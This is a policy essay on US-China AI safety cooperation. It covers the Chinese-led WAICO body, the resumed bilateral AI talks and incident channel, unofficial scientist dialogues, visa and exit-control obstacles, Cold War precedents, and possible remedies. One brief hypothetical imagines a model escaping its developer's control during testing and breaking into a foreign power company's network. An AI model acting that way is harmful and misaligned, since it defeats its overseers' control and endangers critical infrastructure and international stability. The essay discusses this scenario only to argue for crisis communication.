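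- **US sanctions and export controls.** WAICO's signatories include Iran, Cuba and Russia. An American employee who trained Iranian officials might be providing a prohibited service unless US rules exempted the work. Explaining an unpublished technique in Shanghai could also count as an export.
- **Later careers.** A British tester who spent three years in Shanghai might no longer have enough recent residence in Britain to get the security clearance that some jobs at the UK institute require.

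The first two risks affect few visitors, and good immunity rules would reduce them for staff. China can do little about the other two, because they come from American and British rules. An American scientist with a Chinese residence permit could therefore still decide that the job was legally unsafe or bad for their career.

Limited access to models would also hinder safety work in Shanghai. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from mainland China in 2024, and Anthropic does not sell its models there. Without special permission from these companies, a testing team at WAICO could test only Chinese models and others that anyone can download.

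### A seat for poorer countries or a rival bloc

Supporters describe WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. The state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argued in November that developing countries were badly under-represented in AI governance. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* that Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Wu's (2026) report for a Chinese state broadcaster, *World AI Conference*, said foreign guests at the conference also welcomed the new body, but guests at an event hosted by China are not a neutral sample.

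The complaint is fair about the network of AI safety institutes, which has only one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. Ethiopia and Brazil are not in that network but would be in WAICO. The complaint applies less to the UN, since most of the world's governments took part in its Geneva dialogue. Membership in WAICO also doesn't guarantee influence, and nobody can judge how much smaller members will have until its voting rules and budget are public.

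Critics see WAICO as a rival bloc. China Economic Review, summarising a report by Caixin, described it as a push to shape global technology governance outside the UN, and Outlook Business presented it as a way to counter Western dominance. The practical danger is in technical standards, because if WAICO's members and the safety institutes adopted different testing methods, mismatches like the one in the institutes' first joint test could become permanent.

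The bloc may not be a tight one. CCTV reported that members remain free to cooperate with other countries and groups, and Ma said in 2025 that any willing government could join. Brazil and Indonesia have close ties with both China and the West and would gain little from choosing between them. WAICO also has no safety work yet, so it has not split international work on AI safety.

WAICO's planned training may well be useful to poorer countries even if WAICO never tests an advanced model. The fear of a split would deserve more weight if WAICO started writing its own safety standards. Its members could reduce that risk by publishing their test methods and inviting outside laboratories to repeat the tests.

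### American visas and the decision to found WAICO

No documented evidence shows that US visa policy played a part in WAICO's creation. At the July 2026 conference, Xi presented the body as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries). The Chinese government had given the same reason at a press conference in June and added the need to close the digital divide, according to CGTN (2026). Neither explanation mentions US visas.

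Li proposed WAICO two months after Secretary of State Marco Rubio threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas, so the two could be connected. But Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, well before that threat. Chinese officials have also complained for years about foreign restrictions on chips and the movement of talent, so visas may be one part of a wider grievance. The institutes' network was already meeting without China when Li made the proposal. That exclusion is a more plausible motive, though no Chinese official has publicly given it as the reason either.

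## Talks between the United States and China on AI safety

The United States is not a member of WAICO, so American and Chinese officials discuss AI safety in separate talks. The talks resumed in September 2026 after a gap of more than two years. During the gap, researchers and policy experts from the two countries kept meeting unofficially.

### Geneva and the long gap

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Their governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The department of China's foreign ministry that handles North America led the Chinese side.

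Accounts differ on how much technical knowledge the delegations brought. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the Americans to lift export controls. Asia Society says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" and that both sides relied on generalists. Both accounts may be partly right, since the delegation leaders' job titles do not show who came with them. In either case, the problem was the governments' choice of delegates.

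Later in 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. By mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society. Officials had scheduled a second round of talks, but it did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to the White House.

Both governments have at times been reluctant to discuss AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an insider says that during the Biden years China at first did not want to discuss AI at all, partly because it resented American export controls. The Trump administration dismissed AI safety when it took office. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, reports that Xi raised AI with Trump in South Korea in October 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it.

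### The talks resume

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. He wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside government control. They took about four months to begin. On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without such talks.

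On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, though it was actually their first since the talks in Geneva. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the announcement followed a meeting in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue was part of that meeting or who else took part. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

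Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and they scheduled another AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company lost control of a model during a test and the model broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take this for an attack. Washington could use the channel to quickly tell them which model was responsible and how to block it. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had warned in May that governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack.

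Nobody needs a visa to send such a message, but before the channel can work, the two sides have to agree on what counts as an incident and how much a company must reveal about its model. They also need a way to judge whether each other's explanations are true. These are questions for technical experts, who might want to work through them in person.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The report quotes Trump on Taiwan and on relations between the countries, but not on AI, and does not mention the incident channel.

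The American account comes from Trump, who told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He described a shared opinion and no specific commitment, although BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the interview, presents it as an agreement. On the same day, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

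| Summit | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | Xi raised AI | No mention of AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents agreed to start official AI talks | Bessent said talks on "AI protocols" would follow |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November | The same channel, and an agreement to call AI "super intelligence" |
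| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control | Both leaders favour undefined "minimum guardrails" |

The accounts matched best in September, when the governments had something specific to announce, but they still used different terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence".

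It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion on 23 November about how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel, which suggests both were still being developed.

### Officials and technical experts

Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States because they grew out of trade negotiations. Asia Society points out that the Treasury has little experience with AI and that Bessent's small staff will have to coordinate many other agencies. The government's main experts on testing models work at CAISI, the American AI safety institute. Others work at the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. In China, several ministries, the security services and CnAISDA all have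 an interest in AI safety, but no single body is clearly responsible for evaluating the most advanced models.

A Chinese official who comes to the United States on government business normally applies for an A visa, which has no fee and generally requires no interview. The one-month limit on visitor visas for Communist Party members does not affect these officials. They also have little trouble leaving China, because their government is sending them. The United States can still refuse an official, but that would be a diplomatic decision at a time when it wants the talks to happen.

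The type of visa depends on the traveller's job and the purpose of the trip. A tester employed by a Chinese ministry might qualify for an A visa, but many of CnAISDA's experts are professors, and the people who know most about Chinese models work for companies. For a technical workshop in California, these professors and company employees would probably need B-1 visas, which involve an interview and perhaps a security check. A company engineer might also need approval to leave China.

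Secrecy creates a separate problem. American government testers can travel on official passports, but much of what they know about nuclear or cyber risks is classified. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to keep their best-informed engineers at home.

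Politics has also weakened the American experts' position. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its test results. A Chinese specialist who got a visa that summer could have met American testers who had the right knowledge but little authority to make agreements.

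### Concordia AI's American visit

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, sent a delegation to the United States in autumn 2026. In October its members briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. They also attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, met technology companies in New York and Washington, and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the trip, drawing on a report by Politico.

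The delegation included Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who had helped write the International AI Safety Report. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Meetings let researchers ask follow-up questions, which they cannot do when reading Chinese policy papers.

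The visit shows that a Beijing-based safety group could still send people to the United States months after the reports of tighter Chinese exit controls. It is weaker evidence about Chinese scientists in general. Maxwell does not say what visas the visitors used or which citizenships they hold, and someone with a foreign passport could face different rules. Concordia's staff also work for a non-profit, not for one of the companies whose engineers may need exit approval.

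Concordia also brings foreign and Chinese experts together in Shanghai. Its safety forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026 featured Yoshua Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson alongside Chinese researchers, according to AI Safety in China.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior scientists from China and Western countries meet for several days of private discussion. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in 2023. Participants usually sign a joint statement at the end.

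| Meeting | Place | Points in the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | AI developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety |
| March 2024 | Beijing | No AI system should copy itself without human approval or help design weapons of mass destruction |
| September 2024 | Venice | States should prepare together for AI emergencies and fund research on verifying safety claims |
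| July 2025 | Shanghai | Developers should give safety assurances, and countries should agree on limits that others can verify |

The scientists moved from general aims to specific proposals in less than two years. None of the statements binds a government or a company, but the Beijing meeting gave both sides a shared list of dangerous behaviours to test for.

All four meetings took place outside the United States, so the Chinese participants did not need American visas. The organisers may have chosen the cities to avoid visa problems, but the joint statements give no reason for the choice. Some of the cities were also convenient for other reasons. The Berggruen Institute, which helped organise the Venice meeting, has a building there. The Shanghai meeting ended just before the World AI Conference, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, attended both. Chinese participants still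 needed visas for Britain and Italy, and some may have needed their employers' approval.

Other unofficial talks continued while the official ones were frozen. Participants in an annual dialogue on the digital economy discussed AI and semiconductors and drew up recommendations for both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term even as cooperation on policy broke down. The essay cites the International Dialogues, Concordia and a shared glossary of AI terms by Brookings and Tsinghua. These examples show that contact survived, but they don't measure how much there was.

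### The Singapore research priorities

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which safety problems researchers should work on first. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers published the result in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

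The document divides the research into three areas:

- **Assessment:** measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause.
- **Development:** building systems that reliably do what their designers intend.
- **Control:** monitoring systems in use and stepping in when they misbehave.

The part of the list most useful to Chinese and American researchers is meant to identify work that rivals can share without giving up an advantage. For example, a better way to check whether a developer has kept a safety promise helps everyone who relies on that promise. The list does not commit anyone to funding or carrying out the work.

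Singapore was a convenient location because ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, was taking place there that week. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the organisers, explained the choice to Wired by saying that Singapore gets along well with both East and West. Ease of travel may also have mattered, since Chinese citizens can make short visits to Singapore without a visa, and Chinese officials had reportedly advised leading AI researchers earlier that year to avoid the United States. But Tegmark cited political relations, and ICLR alone would have been a good enough reason to choose Singapore.

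### Refused visas and political will

The clearest personal accounts of visa trouble in unofficial US–China dialogue predate the current AI talks. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had cancelled or begun reviewing the visas of as many as 30 Chinese scholars and policy experts in the previous year. One of them, Zhu Feng, an international relations professor at Nanjing University, said FBI agents had crossed out his ten-year visa at Los Angeles airport. American officials suspected some of these scholars of helping Chinese intelligence. People like Zhu regularly take part in unofficial dialogues, so the cancellations directly obstructed such meetings, but they are not evidence that visa trouble kept anyone from a meeting on AI safety.

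The published accounts of the September talks and of Concordia's visit do not name anyone who was unable to take part because they were refused a visa or lacked exit approval. This is weak evidence that there were no such cases, because the accounts do not include full lists of the people invited.

Some Chinese experts see travel restrictions as part of the problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued before the talks resumed that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating scientific exchange and the movement of talented people as security threats. Cai made the same complaint about restrictions on open-source models and cloud services, so she was objecting more broadly to how governments define security.

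Political will explains the long gap in official talks much better than visas do. Diplomats could have travelled at any time between May 2024 and September 2026, as Trump and Xi did. The talks resumed after the two presidents agreed to hold them, and no report links this to a change in visa rules. The governments also want different things from the talks. Roytburg reported that looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests in September, and Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still unresolved in November. The German Marshall Fund had advised low expectations before the Washington summit because the two countries differed in their priorities, politics and business models.

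Asia Society agrees that distrust is fundamental but argues that missing institutions may be the more immediate limit, because leaders can approve a channel that no agency is equipped to run. The Geneva talks support this view, since both presidents backed the first round and no second round followed. But political will and capable institutions are hard to separate, as the White House could have strengthened CAISI in 2026 and instead chose to remove its head.

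Asia Society expects a lasting arrangement, which could include regular exchanges between technical bodies, to take at least one to two years to build. Travel rules would matter more at that stage than they do now. Bessent and He can meet whenever their governments want them to, but the Chinese members of a working group of professors and company engineers would need visas for every session in the United States and might need permission to leave China each time.

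## Neutral venues, remote work and other remedies

If the Chinese members of a working group would need a visa for every session in the United States, the group can meet in another country. Scientists did this during the Cold War, when American consulates turned away many foreign physicists and the Soviet government decided which of its scientists could travel.

### American visas in the 1950s

The Internal Security Act of 1950, or McCarran Act, severely limited visas for foreigners with suspected communist ties. Scientists had to list under oath every organisation they had been associated with in the past fifteen years, and consuls usually forwarded their applications to Washington. In 1952 a committee of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to enter the United States had some difficulty, according to Physics Today's *FAS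 Committee Reports on Visa Situation*. Most of those who got a visa waited between four months and more than a year for it, while organisers rarely sent invitations more than six months ahead.

The federation opposed the policy, and its estimate was well above the roughly sixty refusals and long delays it knew of. It gave more detail on France, where it said consulates had refused almost everyone who had ever belonged to one association of scientific workers. About 70 percent of French scientists had been members. The committee thought this was probably because the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had been the association's president for a year. Proclamation 10043 also counts past affiliations, regardless of what the applicant did while affiliated.

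Admitting the wrong person could damage a consul's career, so in doubtful cases "a no is safer than a yes", as Time's *McCarran Curtain* put it. The United States even refused a visa to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had helped build the American atomic bomb.

Scientific societies began to avoid the country. An international genetics congress in Italy asked its organisers not to recommend holding the next congress anywhere likely to refuse entry to scientists because of their nationality or politics. According to Time, the physicist Victor Weisskopf observed that visa refusals had fallen, but that many foreign scientists had stopped applying.

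### Pugwash and Laxenburg

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada, to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Oliphant, the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan and scientists from the Soviet Union. The meeting was the first in a series that is still named after the village.

In Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the founders, gives reasons other than avoiding American visas for the organisers' choice of Canada. They had already sent invitations for a meeting in New Delhi, but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. They then accepted money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whose one condition was that they meet in his home town, Pugwash, according to Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*. Rotblat's letter in McMaster University's *there are many advantages in holding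 the meeting in Canada* does not list those advantages, though easier entry may have been one.

Canada could admit the Soviet scientists but could not get them out of the Soviet Union. Rotblat credits the Soviet Academy of Sciences with making their attendance possible. The Academy wanted its delegates to match the Western ones in standing and used its influence to send its best people. Nickerson reports that the organisers sent 64 invitations, but only 30 people accepted and 22 came. Many who declined had other engagements, and some feared that the meeting would be politically biased.

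Finding a home for a permanent institute was harder. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought researchers from both blocs together, usually for a year or two, to study shared problems such as energy and water. Scientific organisations from twelve countries founded it in 1972, according to IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. Howard Raiffa, its first director, recalled in a 1992 talk that the founders first chose Britain but dropped it after it expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. France needed a treaty to exempt the institute from tax, but the United States and West Germany objected because a treaty would have implied recognising East Germany. That helped Austria, which offered a dilapidated palace in Laxenburg, near Vienna.

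Austria was acceptable to both blocs but not to every scientist. Raiffa said that some American scientists, mainly Jewish, worried about anti-Semitism there, and that many who preferred France would not go to Austria.

The founders also argued for about six months over who would pick the staff. Western countries insisted that no government could send a scientist without the directors' approval. Under the compromise, the Soviet side submitted long lists of names and the institute chose from them. If nobody was suitable, the Soviet side had to add more names.

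### The 2013 Kepler conference

In September 2013 NASA refused to register six Chinese researchers for a conference on its Kepler space telescope. The conference was due to open on 4 November at the agency's Ames Research Center in California. Ames was controlling access to a government site, and a visa was not the problem for at least one of the six, Ji Wang, who already worked in Debra Fischer's team at Yale.

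Congress restricted NASA's dealings with China in 2011. In March 2013, after the arrest of a Chinese contractor at another NASA centre, the agency's head, Charles Bolden, suspended new credentials for citizens of China and several other countries. Physics Today reported that the conference organisers at Ames wrongly believed the suspension still applied.

Fischer and other prominent astronomers threatened a boycott. One of them, Geoffrey Marcy, said the meeting was about planets "trillions of miles away, with no national security implications" (Sheridan (2013), *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate'*). Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, then told NASA that it did not restrict individual Chinese citizens unless they officially represented their government. Bolden replied that mid-level managers had acted without consulting headquarters and that the researchers could reapply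 (Bolden (2013), *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter*). The astronomers called off the boycott (Physics World, *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*).

Wolf's correction removed NASA's legal reason for the ban, so the boycott alone did not end it. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* suggests that the controversy embarrassed Wolf, so the protest probably brought the correction sooner.

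The scientific committee for the second Kepler Science Conference said it would have looked for another venue if it had known about the ban when it began planning. It learned of the ban only in late September and issued its statement less than four weeks before the conference (Boss, in *Second Kepler Science Conference Statement from the Science Organizing Committee*). Organisers of an AI safety meeting at a government laboratory should therefore ask who may enter the building before they book it.

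### Entry rules in four possible host countries

| Host | Short meeting | Longer research stay |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No visa for up to 30 days | Visa required |
| Switzerland | Schengen visa | National visa and residence permit |
| United Kingdom | Visitor visa | Visa, and often a security certificate for AI research |
| Canada | Visitor visa | Study or work permit, sometimes with security screening |

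Singapore is the easiest of the four for a short meeting. It has admitted holders of ordinary Chinese passports without a visa since February 2024, and had already exempted holders of the official passports that many state university staff use (Immigration & Checkpoints Authority, *ICA Press Release on Mutual 30-Day Visa-Exemption Arrangement*, 2024). The exemption covers business visits (China Daily, *China, Singapore sign visa waiver agreement*, 2024), which should include a workshop. It does not cover work (Beijing Municipal Government, *China-Singapore Mutual Visa Exemption to Start on February 9*, 2024), so a tester on a six-month secondment would need a visa.

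If a meeting moved from California to Geneva, Chinese scientists would have to apply for a Schengen visa instead of an American one. Switzerland is politically neutral, but it requires visas for holders of ordinary Chinese passports. Germany also issues Schengen visas, which cover short trips to most of continental Europe, and its consulate in Guangzhou reportedly refused them to many researchers bound for the Bremen conference.

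The University of Oxford says a British visitor visa covers conferences, talks and meetings about future collaboration. But under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), Britain checks foreigners who come to do research in sensitive subjects, to keep knowledge out of weapons programmes. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists artificial intelligence and computer science among those subjects and exempts citizens of 38 countries, but not Chinese citizens.

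A Chinese scientist who comes to Britain only to listen to talks should not need an ATAS certificate. One who spends two weeks running experiments at a British university probably would, even on a visitor visa, and the host must keep them off site until it has seen the certificate, according to the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. A decision takes at least 30 working days, with no fast track, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Refused applicants can ask for an appeal. The scheme covers only employers licensed to sponsor students, so a job at the UK AI Security Institute probably falls outside it, though the institute does its own vetting.

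Britain rejected about 3 percent of ATAS applications in 2024 and says it processes 98 percent within 30 working days, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). The same article reports waits of up to six months. The government publishes no figures by country, according to its answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*, so the refusal rate for Chinese applicants could be much higher or lower than the overall rate.

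Canada has also become more cautious since Pugwash. In December 2023 its Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit for Yuekang Li, a Chinese doctoral applicant in microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid. The visa officer had counted China's wish to develop the field as part of the threat, according to University Affairs' *A ‘precrime’ has been prevented*. An officer could apply the same reasoning to AI, which is also a Chinese priority. But lawyers writing for Best Lawyers said the decision did not signal a broader change in how Canada screens Chinese students. The case also concerned years of research rather than a short meeting.

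In *Two recent decisions put security over other immigration benefits*, Waldman argued for clear public guidelines. Canada already publishes a list of institutions and fields, including AI, for which it withholds research funding. A similar list for visas would at least let organisers see which guests were likely to have trouble.

### The chance that four experts arrive

Suppose, using invented figures, that organisers invite four Chinese experts to a meeting in the United States. Each expert has an 80 percent chance of getting a visa and a 70 percent chance of getting exit approval, and all the decisions are independent. An expert needs both, so each expert's chance of attending is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

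The probability that all four arrive is 0.56⁴, or about 0.10. The probability that at least two arrive is about 0.77, which is 1 minus the probability that nobody arrives (0.44⁴, about 0.04) and minus the probability that exactly one does (4 × 0.56 × 0.44³, about 0.19).

| Meeting (invented figures) | One given expert arrives | At least two of four arrive | All four arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, both permissions needed | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
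| Visa-free venue, exit approval needed | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| United States, exit approval guaranteed | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

With these figures, guaranteed exit approval would help more than a visa-free venue. Inviting more people would also help. If the organisers invited six experts to the United States, the probability that at least two would arrive is 0.94, slightly higher than if they invited four to the visa-free venue. But extra invitations don't help if the meeting needs one particular engineer.

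In practice, travel decisions are rarely independent. A single Chinese office might approve or refuse a whole delegation. At the visa-free venue, there would then be a 0.70 probability that all four experts arrive and a 0.30 probability that none do. If the office decided each case independently, the probability that none arrive would be less than 0.01.

The two governments may also worry about the same people. An engineer who knows an unreleased model well could face a long American security check and also be refused permission to leave China. If China would stop everyone whom the United States would refuse, each expert's chance of arrival would be 70 percent at either venue, and moving the meeting would not raise it. But Chinese officials have advised AI experts against travel to the United States, so they might approve a trip to Singapore more readily. Moving the meeting would then improve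 the odds by more than the table shows.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Entry visa for Chinese experts | Exit approval | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa-free venue | Not needed | Needed | Short workshops |
| Linked sites, one of them in China | Not needed at the Chinese site | Not needed at the Chinese site | Large meetings |
| Remote participation | Not needed | Not needed, though employers may have to agree | Drafting and tests of public models |
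| Special US visa | Needed, but faster | Needed | Repeated visits to American experts |
| Seat protected by treaty | Host promises entry | Needed | Permanent bodies |

**Visa-free venues** are the simplest remedy for a workshop of a few days. The security objection is that the United States cannot screen the guests. American officials can refuse a US visa to a professor they suspect of reporting to China's security ministry, but they cannot keep the professor out of a workshop in Singapore. Organisers can check publications and employers but have no access to intelligence files. The weaker screening matters little if the speakers present only published methods. American export controls still apply to what Americans share abroad, so moving the workshop does not entitle them to reveal more.

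**Linked sites** help with exit approval only if one of them is in China. Chinese authors had to leave the country to attend any of the three NeurIPS sites. A site in Shanghai would avoid that, but 9 a.m. there in December is 5 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco. People at one site also cannot tell who is listening or recording at the other, which makes frank discussion unlikely. If all the Chinese experts were in Shanghai and all the Americans in California, they would have few private conversations. Sending several foreign experts to Shanghai would help, though their employers might worry about the security of their laptops and phones.

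**Remote participation** costs little, and scientific panels already do most of their work remotely. The federation's committee argued in 1952 that researchers never write down some details of their experiments, and that special techniques often come out only in conversation. Video calls have weakened that argument, since experts can now talk and share a screen from different continents. Chinese employers may still require approval for a foreign online meeting, and Chinese rules may treat remote access to a system as a transfer of technology.

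Confidential testing is much harder remotely. A company can let foreign testers send questions to an unreleased model without giving them a copy. But the company would see the testers' secret questions, and the testers could photograph dangerous answers or collect answers to train a rival model. Some tests require testers to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and few companies would allow that over a connection to a rival country. A supervised room at the company reduces these risks, but the testers have to travel to it. The two countries could also each run an agreed test on their own models and exchange only the scores. That protects the secrets, but neither side can be sure the other ran the test honestly.

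**A special visa for safety experts** has a precedent from the McCarran years. Members of Congress proposed resolutions calling for prompt visa decisions for foreign scholars. If a consul refused an applicant, a board that included scientists could review the case, according to Physics Today. A modern version could set a 30-day deadline and cover a single named meeting. The board would share responsibility for a mistake, which might make consuls less likely to refuse doubtful cases.

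Critics could reply that an intelligence service could easily pass off its agents as AI safety experts, and that some safety techniques also help developers build stronger models. Scientists on a review board might not be allowed to see secret evidence against an applicant. Limiting the visa to one short visit would reduce the risk of espionage but not solve the problem of secret evidence. More consular staff and better tracking might achieve as much without a new visa category, since similar changes greatly shortened security checks in the early 2000s.

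**A seat protected by treaty** gives a permanent body the strongest claim to bring its experts into the host country. The UN Headquarters Agreement shows that such a promise is valuable but limited, since the United States has still refused some visitors. Hosts have reason to hesitate because a spy could enter as a delegate or staff member, and immunity could make prosecution harder. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, so it is poorly suited to a body that wants to meet soon. IIASA worked without one, so a small technical institute could start under an ordinary agreement with its host.

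None of these options makes China let an expert travel abroad. Organisers can make approval more likely by inviting people early, sending a precise agenda and letting speakers clear their slides in advance. An AI safety institute could also follow IIASA's practice and ask Beijing for a long list of experts it would allow to go. Beijing could leave out anyone who knew too much or spoke too freely, and Western governments might suspect it had chosen people to collect information. So the institute should keep the right to reject every name and ask for more, as IIASA did.
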